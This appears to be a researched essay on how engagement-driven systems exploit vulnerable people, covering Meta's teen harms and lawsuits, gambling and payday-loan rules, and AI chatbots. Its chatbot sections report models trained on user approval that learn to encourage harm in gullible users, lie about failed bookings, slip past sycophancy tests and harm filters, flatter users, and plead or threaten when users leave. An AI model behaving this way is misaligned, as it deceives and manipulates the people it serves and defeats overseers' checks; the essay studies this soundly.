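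Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, disputed that answer in 2025, testifying to a US Senate committee that the company did let advertisers reach teenagers at such moments. Meta called her account false. The document shows that staff thought advertisers would value the ability, but no campaign is known to have used it. An auction might produce a similar result without an emotional label. If teenagers click on more beauty advertisements after deleting a selfie, and the system records deletions, it will predict a higher chance of a click at that moment.

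By 2019, Facebook's researchers had written about Instagram, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," on a slide that The Wall Street Journal (2021) published. Facebook replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that the figure referred to girls who already had body image issues. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and sadness, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

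The correction is fair, but it describes the vulnerable group. The exception among the 12 was body image, which appearance-heavy posts are especially likely to affect. In a company survey of 50,590 people in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their looks, according to Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and Teens*. All of these figures come from asking users how Instagram had affected them, which they may not know.

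Court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025 also describe a 2020 Meta experiment, called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The plaintiffs say Meta buried them, and Stone said the method was flawed. Participants in such a study know they have stopped using Facebook and may report feeling better because they expect to, but Meta could have run a better experiment if it doubted the method.

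The scam documents come closest to showing managers making a decision about money. According to Reuters, in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said this was a projection and not a firm limit. Meta's staff had also concluded that fines of up to $1 billion would be far less than the revenue from scams, according to *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, a summary of the reporting.

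Nothing published shows anyone at Meta ordering a system to find girls who disliked their bodies or people who fell for scams. The ranking formulas reached them without such an order. But staff later told the company about both problems, and it kept ranking by engagement. It also added safety features, such as separate accounts for teenagers, that former employees consider cosmetic. By then Meta was in much the same position as the casino manager who kept the late-night bonus after seeing the analyst's figures. It had more reason to act on scams than on the body-image problem, because nobody disputed that scams harmed their victims.

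### What the courts have decided

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide whether platforms were liable for addicting a young user. It found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent and contributed to the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman, known as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta's share of the award was 70%.

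Negligence requires only that a company failed to take reasonable care, but under California law jurors may award punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include consciously disregarding people's safety. So the jury evidently thought the companies knew enough to be blamed for continuing, but it did not have to find that they wanted to hurt anyone.

The verdict is less informative about personalization. Lawyers in these suits concentrate on features that every user gets, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, partly because US law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. A jury could therefore find a platform negligent without considering whether it sent vulnerable users different posts. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict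 over users' social media addiction* (2026).

A second major trial opened in August in Oakland, California, where four states accused Meta of deliberately designing features to addict children and hiding the danger. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company cared about how often and how long people used its products, even when that use harmed them. He added that Meta earns nothing from people who put its apps down (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending Meta's safety record when the company settled.

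Meta agreed to pay states and territories up to $17.1 billion, about a month of its revenue, and to change how its apps work for teenagers. It admitted no wrongdoing. About $5 billion of the total depends on whether its rivals accept similar terms, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalized, but the agreement does not change infinite scroll.

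A second Los Angeles trial, due in late October, was to test two teenagers' claims. TikTok and YouTube settled with both teenagers first, and Meta did so around the start of the trial. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Later that month, YouTube was close to a deal with school districts worth up to $3 billion, according to Campbell's *YouTube could pay $3 billion to settle social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). A separate $25 billion penalty against Meta in New Mexico, which the company plans to appeal, concerned misleading statements about privacy and hate speech, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

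Settlements can compensate people without establishing what a company's ranking system did to them. The Oakland agreement ended the trial before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, could testify. It gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, which might show what vulnerable teenagers were being sent. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

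## Chatbots trained on user feedback, and the training fixes that were tried

Outsiders can retrain some language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because several companies let anyone download and modify theirs. They have no such access to Instagram's ranking system, so they can't test how it would treat vulnerable teenagers under a different objective. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used downloadable models for the clearest experiment so far on exploitation without intent.

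### Training a chatbot on approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and decided how each user would rate a reply. The researchers then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like those with a thumbs up more likely and replies like those with a thumbs down less likely. They repeated the process with the updated model and more simulated users until approval stopped rising. The method suits a chatbot company because it needs only ratings of single replies, which users give for free.

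| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage the urge |
| Booking assistant | A ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Personal advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
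| Politics | An answer to a politically charged question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

At this stage every simulated user rewarded the bad replies, so it's not surprising that the model learned to give them. The original model had behaved well almost everywhere, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because it assumed that the harmful choice would turn out well and that the user would then rate the chatbot more highly.

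### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with a drug problem would probably dislike a chatbot that told them to take the drug. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with ever smaller shares of users who rewarded such replies, down to 2%. They described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. After training, the model encouraged harmful behavior in the 2% and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

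When the researchers gave the trained model two messages that differed only in the description of the user's character, it gave sound advice to one user and encouragement to the other. The result also held when they didn't tell the model that these users were gullible, so it could evidently use other details as a proxy, much as the hypothetical casino used late-night play.

An example with invented numbers shows why training on user feedback leads a chatbot to respond differently to easily manipulated users. Suppose 60% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of encouragement, while 20% of easily manipulated users approve of sound advice and 90% approve of encouragement.

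| What the model does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 60% | 20% | 59.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 60% | 90% | 60.6% |

Treating the two groups differently raises overall approval by only 1.4 points, so a company that tracked the average would hardly notice. The model still learns to treat them differently because it trains on individual conversations, and the same kind of user keeps approving of encouragement.

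The model had not been told to manipulate anyone. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. It was also often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces a reply, so it can't establish what the model was trying to do. But a company that checked the reasoning for malicious intent would mostly find stated concern for the user.

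The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. It shows what training does if 2% of users reward harmful advice, but not how many real users would do so. The result is more plausible because Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found, in a study with real people, that training on human approval can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right.

Ordinary users may be easier to exploit than the paid raters Wen and colleagues studied, because users' messages reveal a lot about them. A model trained on user feedback could learn which tricks work on which users. With paid raters, the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

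### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues used published tests to check their trained models for toxic language and for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear even when it is wrong or unwise. Models trained entirely on easily manipulated users often scored about the same as before training. The model for which 2% of the training users were easily manipulated scored no differently from the original.

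The questions in these tests are worded the same way for everyone, without the personal details that prompted the harmful replies. Reading real conversations would help, but not much if the reviewer chose them at random. A sample of 100 would include, on average, two conversations with the vulnerable 2%, and would have a 13% chance of including none.

Another language model, used as a judge, could recognize most of the harmful replies in the therapy and politics settings, but it often missed the subtler ones in the booking and advice settings. A judge also needs conversations like those in the training data, which outside testers usually don't have.

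### The fixes that Williams and colleagues tried

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of good and bad replies. Even when this material made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. But it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company relying on those tests would have believed the fix had worked.

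They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and remove any in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried filtering with a plain instruction, with a written list of principles, and with a harm score from 1 to 5 and a strict cutoff. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the better ones didn't add up when they were combined.

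The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the model mostly stopped lying about failed bookings, which users would eventually have discovered. Instead, it learned to discourage people from booking at all, using questions they might never recognize as manipulation, such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

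The researchers found similar harm when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the original Llama model. They also tried rewarding the model for results over up to ten exchanges, which in theory strengthens the incentive to change users over time. Harm didn't increase much, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence that longer planning is safe.

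### Later proposals

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the standard method of training on human preferences, though meant to improve a model's behavior, can make sycophancy worse because flaws in people's feedback can lead the model to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that requirements such as truthfulness and safety should in some situations act as limits that no amount of user approval can outweigh. Training could not then reward a false answer for being comforting. But something still has to detect that the answer is false or harmful, which Williams and colleagues' filter often failed to do.

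Changing a chatbot's instructions is cheaper than retraining it. *CogManip* (2026) tested 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 simulated conversations and found that changing the objective in the instructions was a feasible defense. The study used simulated users and an AI judge, so it does not show how well such instructions would protect real people who are upset or determined to get a particular answer.

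### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained of absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the chatbot's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring an earlier version of the model on April 28.

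In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

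Suppose an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If training counts approval a quarter as much as quality, the honest reply wins by 9.25 to 8.25. If training counts them equally, the flattering reply wins by 15 to 13, even though the quality scores are the same.

The new version did well in OpenAI's routine tests before the launch, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that trial users were also more likely to come back daily. Employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found this version too eager to continue conversations and validate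 users. Managers hadn't asked for flattery, but they gave the usage figures more weight than the team's warning.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews. It also said that problems with a model's honesty or personality could now block a launch even when trial results looked good, and that it would sometimes let volunteers test updates early.

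Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored as an immediate fix was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it partly to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. It remained the default until August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found the new model better at detecting mental health problems, though it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found a clear improvement in simulated crises, but the model still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

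### Who was hurt by an agreeable chatbot

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so some people would have had a crisis while using it regardless of what it said. But in several cases its replies supported the user's delusions. For example, it told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation.

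*Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' wellbeing, describes how a chatbot can learn to endorse whatever users believe if they reward it for being supportive. Someone losing touch with reality may then take its sympathy as confirmation of their beliefs.

This differs from the experiment with the 2%, in which the model gave vulnerable people a different kind of advice. A chatbot that agrees with everybody treats its users alike but does the most damage to those whose beliefs or plans are most dangerous. The published accounts of the April update don't show that it flattered vulnerable people more than others. Stored user histories could allow a chatbot to do that. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

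OpenAI and MIT researchers had already surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people they had asked to use it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab reported that people who formed attachments easily, or who saw the chatbot as a friend, were also more likely to have bad outcomes. These findings are correlations, and part of the explanation may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

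### Companions built for engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated aim was to increase engagement. In weeklong tests on real users, seven of the eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025 did better than the version they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

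An average gain doesn't show whose behavior changed. If everyone had started with the same usage, a 19.4% rise could mean that each person chatted about a fifth more, or that 5% of people chatted nearly five times as much. The measures Nie and colleagues list include reply length, emoji count and how often the characters sounded preachy, but not whether users were better off. A week is also too short to detect most harm.

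Meta built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, but decided not to train its chatbot characters directly on those predictions. People tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them and wishing them good night, so a character trained on those ratings would learn to flatter users. Meta instead used the predictions to help choose training examples, and relied mainly on trained raters who judged which replies were more engaging.

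Even with this safer method, one version of the characters earned much higher predicted scores while their users engaged with them 2.9% less. Meta then limited how strongly training could optimize for the score. The limits make training results a better guide to real engagement, but they don't protect people who are harmed by engaging more.

### Chatbots that plead when users say goodbye

When a user says goodbye to a chatbot is a good time to check whether the company respects the user's wish to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps that offer artificial friends, partners or wellness support. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with each chatbot and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there.

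| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that the business model matters, but Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in many ways.

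The audit also can't show that training for engagement produced the pleading. Chai's maker had published research on training chatbots for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. Some characters may plead because their creators wrote them that way, or because the underlying model learned from fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether pleading works on real people. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those told the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.23. Guilt and pressure also kept people longer, but not by as much.

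The researchers traced the extra engagement mainly to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of these the person repeated that they wanted to leave. If a system were judged by messages sent, all of this would count as success. In a final experiment, though, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that measured retention over several months might learn to avoid the clumsier ones.

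The chatbots' pleas came after only four messages, before the systems could have learned much about the user. The audit therefore shows pressure applied to everyone rather than targeting of lonely people, although lonely people may find that pressure harder to resist.

Longer relationships with chatbots can be more intense. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on 16 young adults' descriptions of their romances with AI companions, and most also shared parts of their chats. When a student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant had decided to delete her app because she no longer needed it, but her companion's emotional farewell made her doubt the decision.

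When a third participant tried to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure in a novel, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from training for engagement, though the company still allowed the character to say it. The study shows that leaving can be hard even for someone who has decided to go. It can't show how often companions behave this way, because Chen and Hiniker recruited participants partly from people who had posted about their AI relationships.

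### How easily a hidden aim sways people

Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn manipulation, but they tested this only with simulated users. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested real people with models already instructed to manipulate. They randomly assigned 233 participants to financial or emotional problems and to one of three versions of GPT-4o.

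The neutral version was meant to help participants. A second version had the hidden aim of steering them toward a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated four options, such as different fitness trackers or ways of handling criticism at work, before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
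|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim had nearly the same effect without the list of tactics. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the harmful financial choices, including 35.8% for the neutral version, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

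Between 76% and 87% of participants in the manipulated groups still found their chatbot helpful. A company that relied on user ratings to detect manipulation would therefore miss much of it, and training on those ratings could reward it.

The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to sway. Participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful financial option. All three versions received each participant's personality scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much personalization contributed.

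*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a smaller study of 120 participants, found that manipulative wording changed how much they trusted a chatbot and complied with it. Appeals to authority had the strongest and longest-lasting effect.

### Advertising, subscriptions and stated policies

A chatbot with a hidden aim resembles a shopping assistant that earns an undisclosed commission. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* gives the example of a traveler who can't tell whether a chatbot recommended a hotel because it is the best choice or because the hotel paid. Perplexity began experimenting with ads in its AI search service in 2024, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have also put ads in AI products. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test them in the free version of ChatGPT.

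Advertising can make a long conversation profitable. Suppose an hour of chat costs a company 10 cents to provide. Without advertising, someone who talks for an extra 50 hours a month costs it $5. If it can sell 30 cents of advertising an hour, it makes a $10 profit on those hours. The company then has a reason to prolong conversations, as a social media company does, and to influence what people buy.

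With a flat subscription, the company gains from attachment instead. A lonely user who pays $20 a month and stays for a year rather than three months brings in another $180. Many companion apps have both incentives. When De Freitas and colleagues tested them, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and all five commercial apps sold premium extras.

Companies' stated policies differ. When OpenAI announced its advertising test, it said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it did not optimize for time spent. Anthropic said the following month that its chatbot Claude would remain free of advertising. Meta's researchers describe engagement as the goal for its chatbot characters.

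OpenAI's policy on time spent doesn't rule out other usage targets. The company told The New York Times that it wanted "healthy engagement" and tracked whether people returned as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal without trying to lengthen conversations, but daily return was also one of the measures on which the flattering version had done best.

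## Which laws and rules have reduced it?

Few laws require companies to stop rewarding personalization systems for daily visits or extra deposits. Most limit the offers a company can make, the prices it can charge or the data it can use. A restricted practice may therefore become rarer while customers keep losing as much money in other ways, so judging a rule requires evidence of what happened to customers as well as to the practice.

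### Britain's rules on VIP schemes

Britain's October 2020 rules for gambling VIP schemes have unusually good before-and-after figures. Before making a customer a VIP, an operator must assess whether their spending is affordable and sustainable and look for signs of gambling harm, according to *Gambling Commission publishes new guidance for VIP customers*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The operator also needs up-to-date evidence of the customer's identity, occupation and source of funds.

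The Gambling Commission's *High Value Customers* (2020) tells operators to be cautious if a VIP's money comes from a redundancy payment or an inheritance. Operators must review each VIP's account at least every three months and suspend VIP status immediately if the customer fails a check. The staff who check customers should be separate from the hosts who look after them, and hosts must not become a customer's "friend or confidant". A named senior executive is accountable for each VIP scheme.

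Under the VIP rules, an operator can't give a customer VIP rewards until the customer passes a check, so it must withhold them when it knows too little to decide. Sky Betting kept sending offers to RTM because he never triggered its harm check. The VIP rules should lead an operator to refuse rewards to a man gambling away all his wages, however small his wages are.

The Gambling Commission collected membership figures from a sample of operators.

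| | Before the rules | After the rules, 2021 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators giving figures | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| VIP customers | 42,349 | 1,711 | 1,616 |
| Average per scheme | 1,925 | 95 | 90 |
| Median per scheme | 166 | 36 | 66 |

Membership fell sharply and stayed down. The Commission estimated the fall at 90%, according to SBC News (2025). The raw totals show a 96% fall, but fewer operators supplied figures after the change, and one scheme had 22,000 of the earlier members. The median scheme shrank by 79%.

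Much of the drop came before the rules took effect. VIP membership had already fallen 70% by October 2020, according to the Institute of Licensing's *Gambling Commission new rules to stamp out irresponsible ‘VIP customer’ practices* (2020). If both percentages start from the same total, 70 of every 100 VIPs left before the rules and another 20 afterward. The Commission had told the industry earlier that year to clean up its schemes, and critics wanted them banned, so the threat of regulation may have reduced membership more than the rules themselves did. The pandemic, which stopped most sport that spring, may also have contributed.

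In 2023–24, VIPs brought in £63 million for twelve operators that reported figures to the Gambling Commission, or 3% of those operators' revenue. The Commission published no comparable share from before the rules, so it isn't clear how far the share fell.

The totals also combine opposite trends. VIP revenue at eight online operators was £16.5 million in 2021–22, rose the next year, then fell to £10.9 million in 2023–24. At four land-based casinos, it grew from £19.2 million to £52.4 million over the same period. English casinos were closed until May 2021, so some of that growth was probably a recovery from the pandemic. The Commission points out that higher VIP revenue doesn't prove any operator broke the rules.

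The 2024 survey covered 30 operators that together held about 40% of the British market. Large companies were overrepresented, and the operators supplied all the figures themselves.

### Did harm fall, or did the bonuses move?

In the Commission's case files, its researchers found 44 cases from 2018 and 2019 in which someone alleged that a VIP scheme had contributed to a customer's gambling, but only two from 2022 and 2023. Cases can take years to reach the regulator, so a few more from the later period may still appear. Britain also banned gambling with credit cards in April 2020, which could have prevented some of the worst losses.

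Complaints about VIP schemes were likely to fall once most VIPs had lost their status, whether or not those customers gambled less. The Gambling Commission acknowledges that it has no way of monitoring whether scheme members are being harmed. It has even less information about the roughly 40,000 people who stopped being VIPs, who may have cut back, kept gambling without the perks, or started gambling elsewhere.

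None of the operators surveyed said they gave selected customers bespoke incentives outside a VIP scheme, but saying so would have come close to admitting to an undeclared scheme. The guidance excludes non-personalized bonuses offered to large numbers of people, and it covers personalized ones only when they are linked to high spending or frequent play. An automated £20 bonus for customers whom a model predicts will respond strongly might therefore fall outside the guidance, especially if they haven't yet spent much. The Commission hasn't published figures on whether such bonuses became more common after 2020.

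Bank records could show how losing VIP status affected gamblers' losses. In a hypothetical example, former VIPs' average losses fall from £10,000 to £7,000 a year, while those of equally heavy gamblers who were never VIPs fall from £10,000 to £9,000. Losing VIP status would then account for about £2,000 of the former VIPs' £3,000 fall.

### The British cap on payday loan costs

In January 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British lenders, capped the price of payday loans. Interest and fees can't exceed 0.8% of the loan per day, default charges can't exceed £15, and borrowers never have to repay more than twice what they borrowed.

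The last limit removes the profit from keeping someone in debt. At 0.8% a day, the charges on a £100 loan reach £100 after 125 days, and the lender earns nothing more from it. The American borrower in the earlier example paid $525 in fees on a $350 debt by taking ten loans in a row, while a British lender that kept extending one £350 loan could collect at most £350 in charges. But a borrower who repays and later takes out a new loan starts again under a new limit.

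Britain's competition authority counted 10.2 million payday loans in 2012, worth £2.8 billion. In the year to June 2018, the FCA counted 5.4 million, worth £1.3 billion. In a 2017 review of its cap on payday loan costs, the FCA estimated that 760,000 borrowers were saving a total of £150 million a year, or about £200 each. It also reported that debt charities were seeing far fewer people with payday loan problems.

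Earlier measures would have cut lending even without the cap, though they wouldn't have lowered the price of the remaining loans. In 2014 the FCA had already limited lenders to two renewals and two attempts to take a repayment from a borrower's bank account. That October, Wonga, then the best-known lender, agreed to write off the debts of 330,000 customers after the regulator criticized its affordability checks.

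The FCA expected the cap to cut off about 70,000 people, 7% of borrowers, and some feared these people would turn to loan sharks. The 2017 review found no evidence of this, and 63% of the rejected applicants it surveyed thought they were better off without the loan. But people may not admit to a regulator's interviewer that they use a loan shark. In 2022 the Centre for Social Justice, a think tank, estimated that as many as 1.08 million people in England were borrowing from illegal lenders, compared with an official estimate of 310,000 in 2010. The two estimates used different methods, and the pandemic came between them, so the cap may have had little to do with the difference.

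A stricter cap could have a different effect. The British cap works out to 292% a year, which still lets lenders make money. Illinois capped rates at 36% in 2021, and Brandon Bolen, Gregory Elliehausen and Thomas Miller found that lending to people with poor credit fell sharply afterward. Many former borrowers they surveyed wanted their old lenders back, although people who want a loan are not necessarily worse off without it.

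British payday loans clearly became cheaper after the cap. It is less certain that borrowers' finances improved, because no published study has used loans made since 2015 to repeat Gathergood and colleagues' comparison of accepted and rejected applicants.

### Google's ban on payday loan advertisements

In July 2016 Google stopped accepting ads for loans due within 60 days. In the United States, it also stopped accepting ads for loans with an annual rate of 36% or more. Upturn had found payday lenders' ads beside searches where Google's earlier policy didn't allow them. A complete ban is easier to enforce because Google no longer has to judge whether a search reveals desperation.

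Google enforced its payday loan policy, and said it disabled more than 5 million payday loan advertisements in the first six months. Advertisers were still trying to run these advertisements in large numbers, and the count excludes any that Google missed.

There seems to be no published estimate of whether people borrowed less as a result. Lenders could still appear in the unpaid search results, advertise on other search engines, or lengthen their loans to 61 days in countries without the limit on rates. They could also lend through apps, and Google didn't apply the 36% limit to American loan apps in its store until 2019. A rule based on interest rates is hard to apply to cash-advance apps, because most of them don't state one. Repeating Upturn's test searches would at least show how often someone searching for rent money still reaches a payday lender.

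### Belgium's loot-box ban

In April 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes were illegal gambling under existing law, and threatened companies with criminal prosecution. Some large companies complied, including Electronic Arts, which stopped selling Belgian players the currency used to buy random packs of footballers in its *FIFA* games.

In 2022, Leon Xiao, a researcher who studies loot-box regulation, checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium, which had banned loot boxes. He found that 82 still made money from paid random rewards. Among the games on the list rated suitable for children aged 12 and over, about 80% had them. An earlier study of the top 100 iPhone games in Britain, where loot boxes were legal, found them in 77%. The lists were a year apart and contained different games, so the higher Belgian share doesn't mean the ban made loot boxes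 more common, but there is no sign that it made them rarer in popular phone games.

The regulator wasn't carrying out its threat effectively. That may have favored less scrupulous companies, since a player who could no longer buy *FIFA* packs could spend the money in a game whose maker had ignored the ban. Parents may also have wrongly thought their children were protected. Xiao counted games rather than spending, so Belgians may still have spent less on loot boxes overall if the companies that complied had been the biggest sellers.

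The Dutch regulator interpreted its country's law similarly and fined Electronic Arts €10 million over the *FIFA* packs. The country's highest administrative court canceled the fine in 2022, ruling that the packs were part of a larger game of skill.

Britain has relied on the games industry to regulate its own use of loot boxes. In the House of Lords in January 2026, Lord Butler said independent research showed that companies weren't applying the industry's rules effectively. A minister, Baroness Twycross, answered that loot boxes don't legally count as gambling because players can't cash out what they win (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

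### Limits on gambling bonuses

In 2021, Spain banned online gambling operators from offering bonuses to new customers, though they could still offer them to people who had held a verified account for at least 30 days. According to the Spanish regulator, online gambling revenue fell from €851 million in 2020 to €815 million in 2021, then rose to €963 million in 2022 and €1.24 billion in 2023. Spain's Supreme Court struck down the restriction in 2024.

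Without the ban, revenue might have grown even faster, because online gambling was expanding in many countries. But the Spanish rule did little about targeting based on inferred vulnerabilities. An operator knows almost nothing about new customers, but after 30 days it has a record of when they play, how they react to losses and which offers bring them back.

In January 2026 Britain banned promotions that require customers to try more than one type of gambling. It also limited wagering requirements, which set how much customers must stake before they can withdraw a bonus, to ten times the bonus. If a £10 bonus has to be staked 50 times on a slot game that keeps 5% of each stake, the customer must stake £500 and loses £25 on average, which is more than the bonus. At ten times, the average loss is £5.

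This protects customers who misjudge what a bonus is worth. It may not help someone with an addiction, because a more generous bonus also gives them more reason to start playing again. Ministers said in February that they had commissioned an evaluation, but it's too early for good evidence of the effect.

Simpler rules have been easier to enforce. In 2023 the Gambling Commission fined Paddy Power £490,000 for sending a promotional notification to people who had barred themselves from gambling, according to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025). The regulator needed only the list of barred customers and a record of the message, not proof that an algorithm had detected anyone's addiction.

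In September 2026 a House of Lords committee recommended banning gambling advertising as soon as practicable, with sensible exemptions. The government refused in November but agreed to close a legal gap that limits ministers' powers over online gambling advertisements, according to *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026).

### Why consent gives weak protection

Data protection law often lets a company use personal data for marketing if the customer agrees. RTM's case against Sky Betting tested how much this consent condition protects a person with an addiction.

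Sky Betting sent one customer at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018, about two a day, The Guardian reported. He lost £46,000. When he stopped playing, the company's records marked him as someone to "win back".

The customer had formally agreed to nearly all of this. According to the Court of Appeal, he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie notice when he activated his account in April 2017. He received no direct marketing until late July, when the company recorded that he had opted in. In April 2018, before new European data rules took effect, he ticked boxes to confirm he had read and accepted new terms and a privacy notice, and chose to keep his marketing preferences. He remembered none of this, and said that if he had ticked the boxes, it was to make the notices go away.

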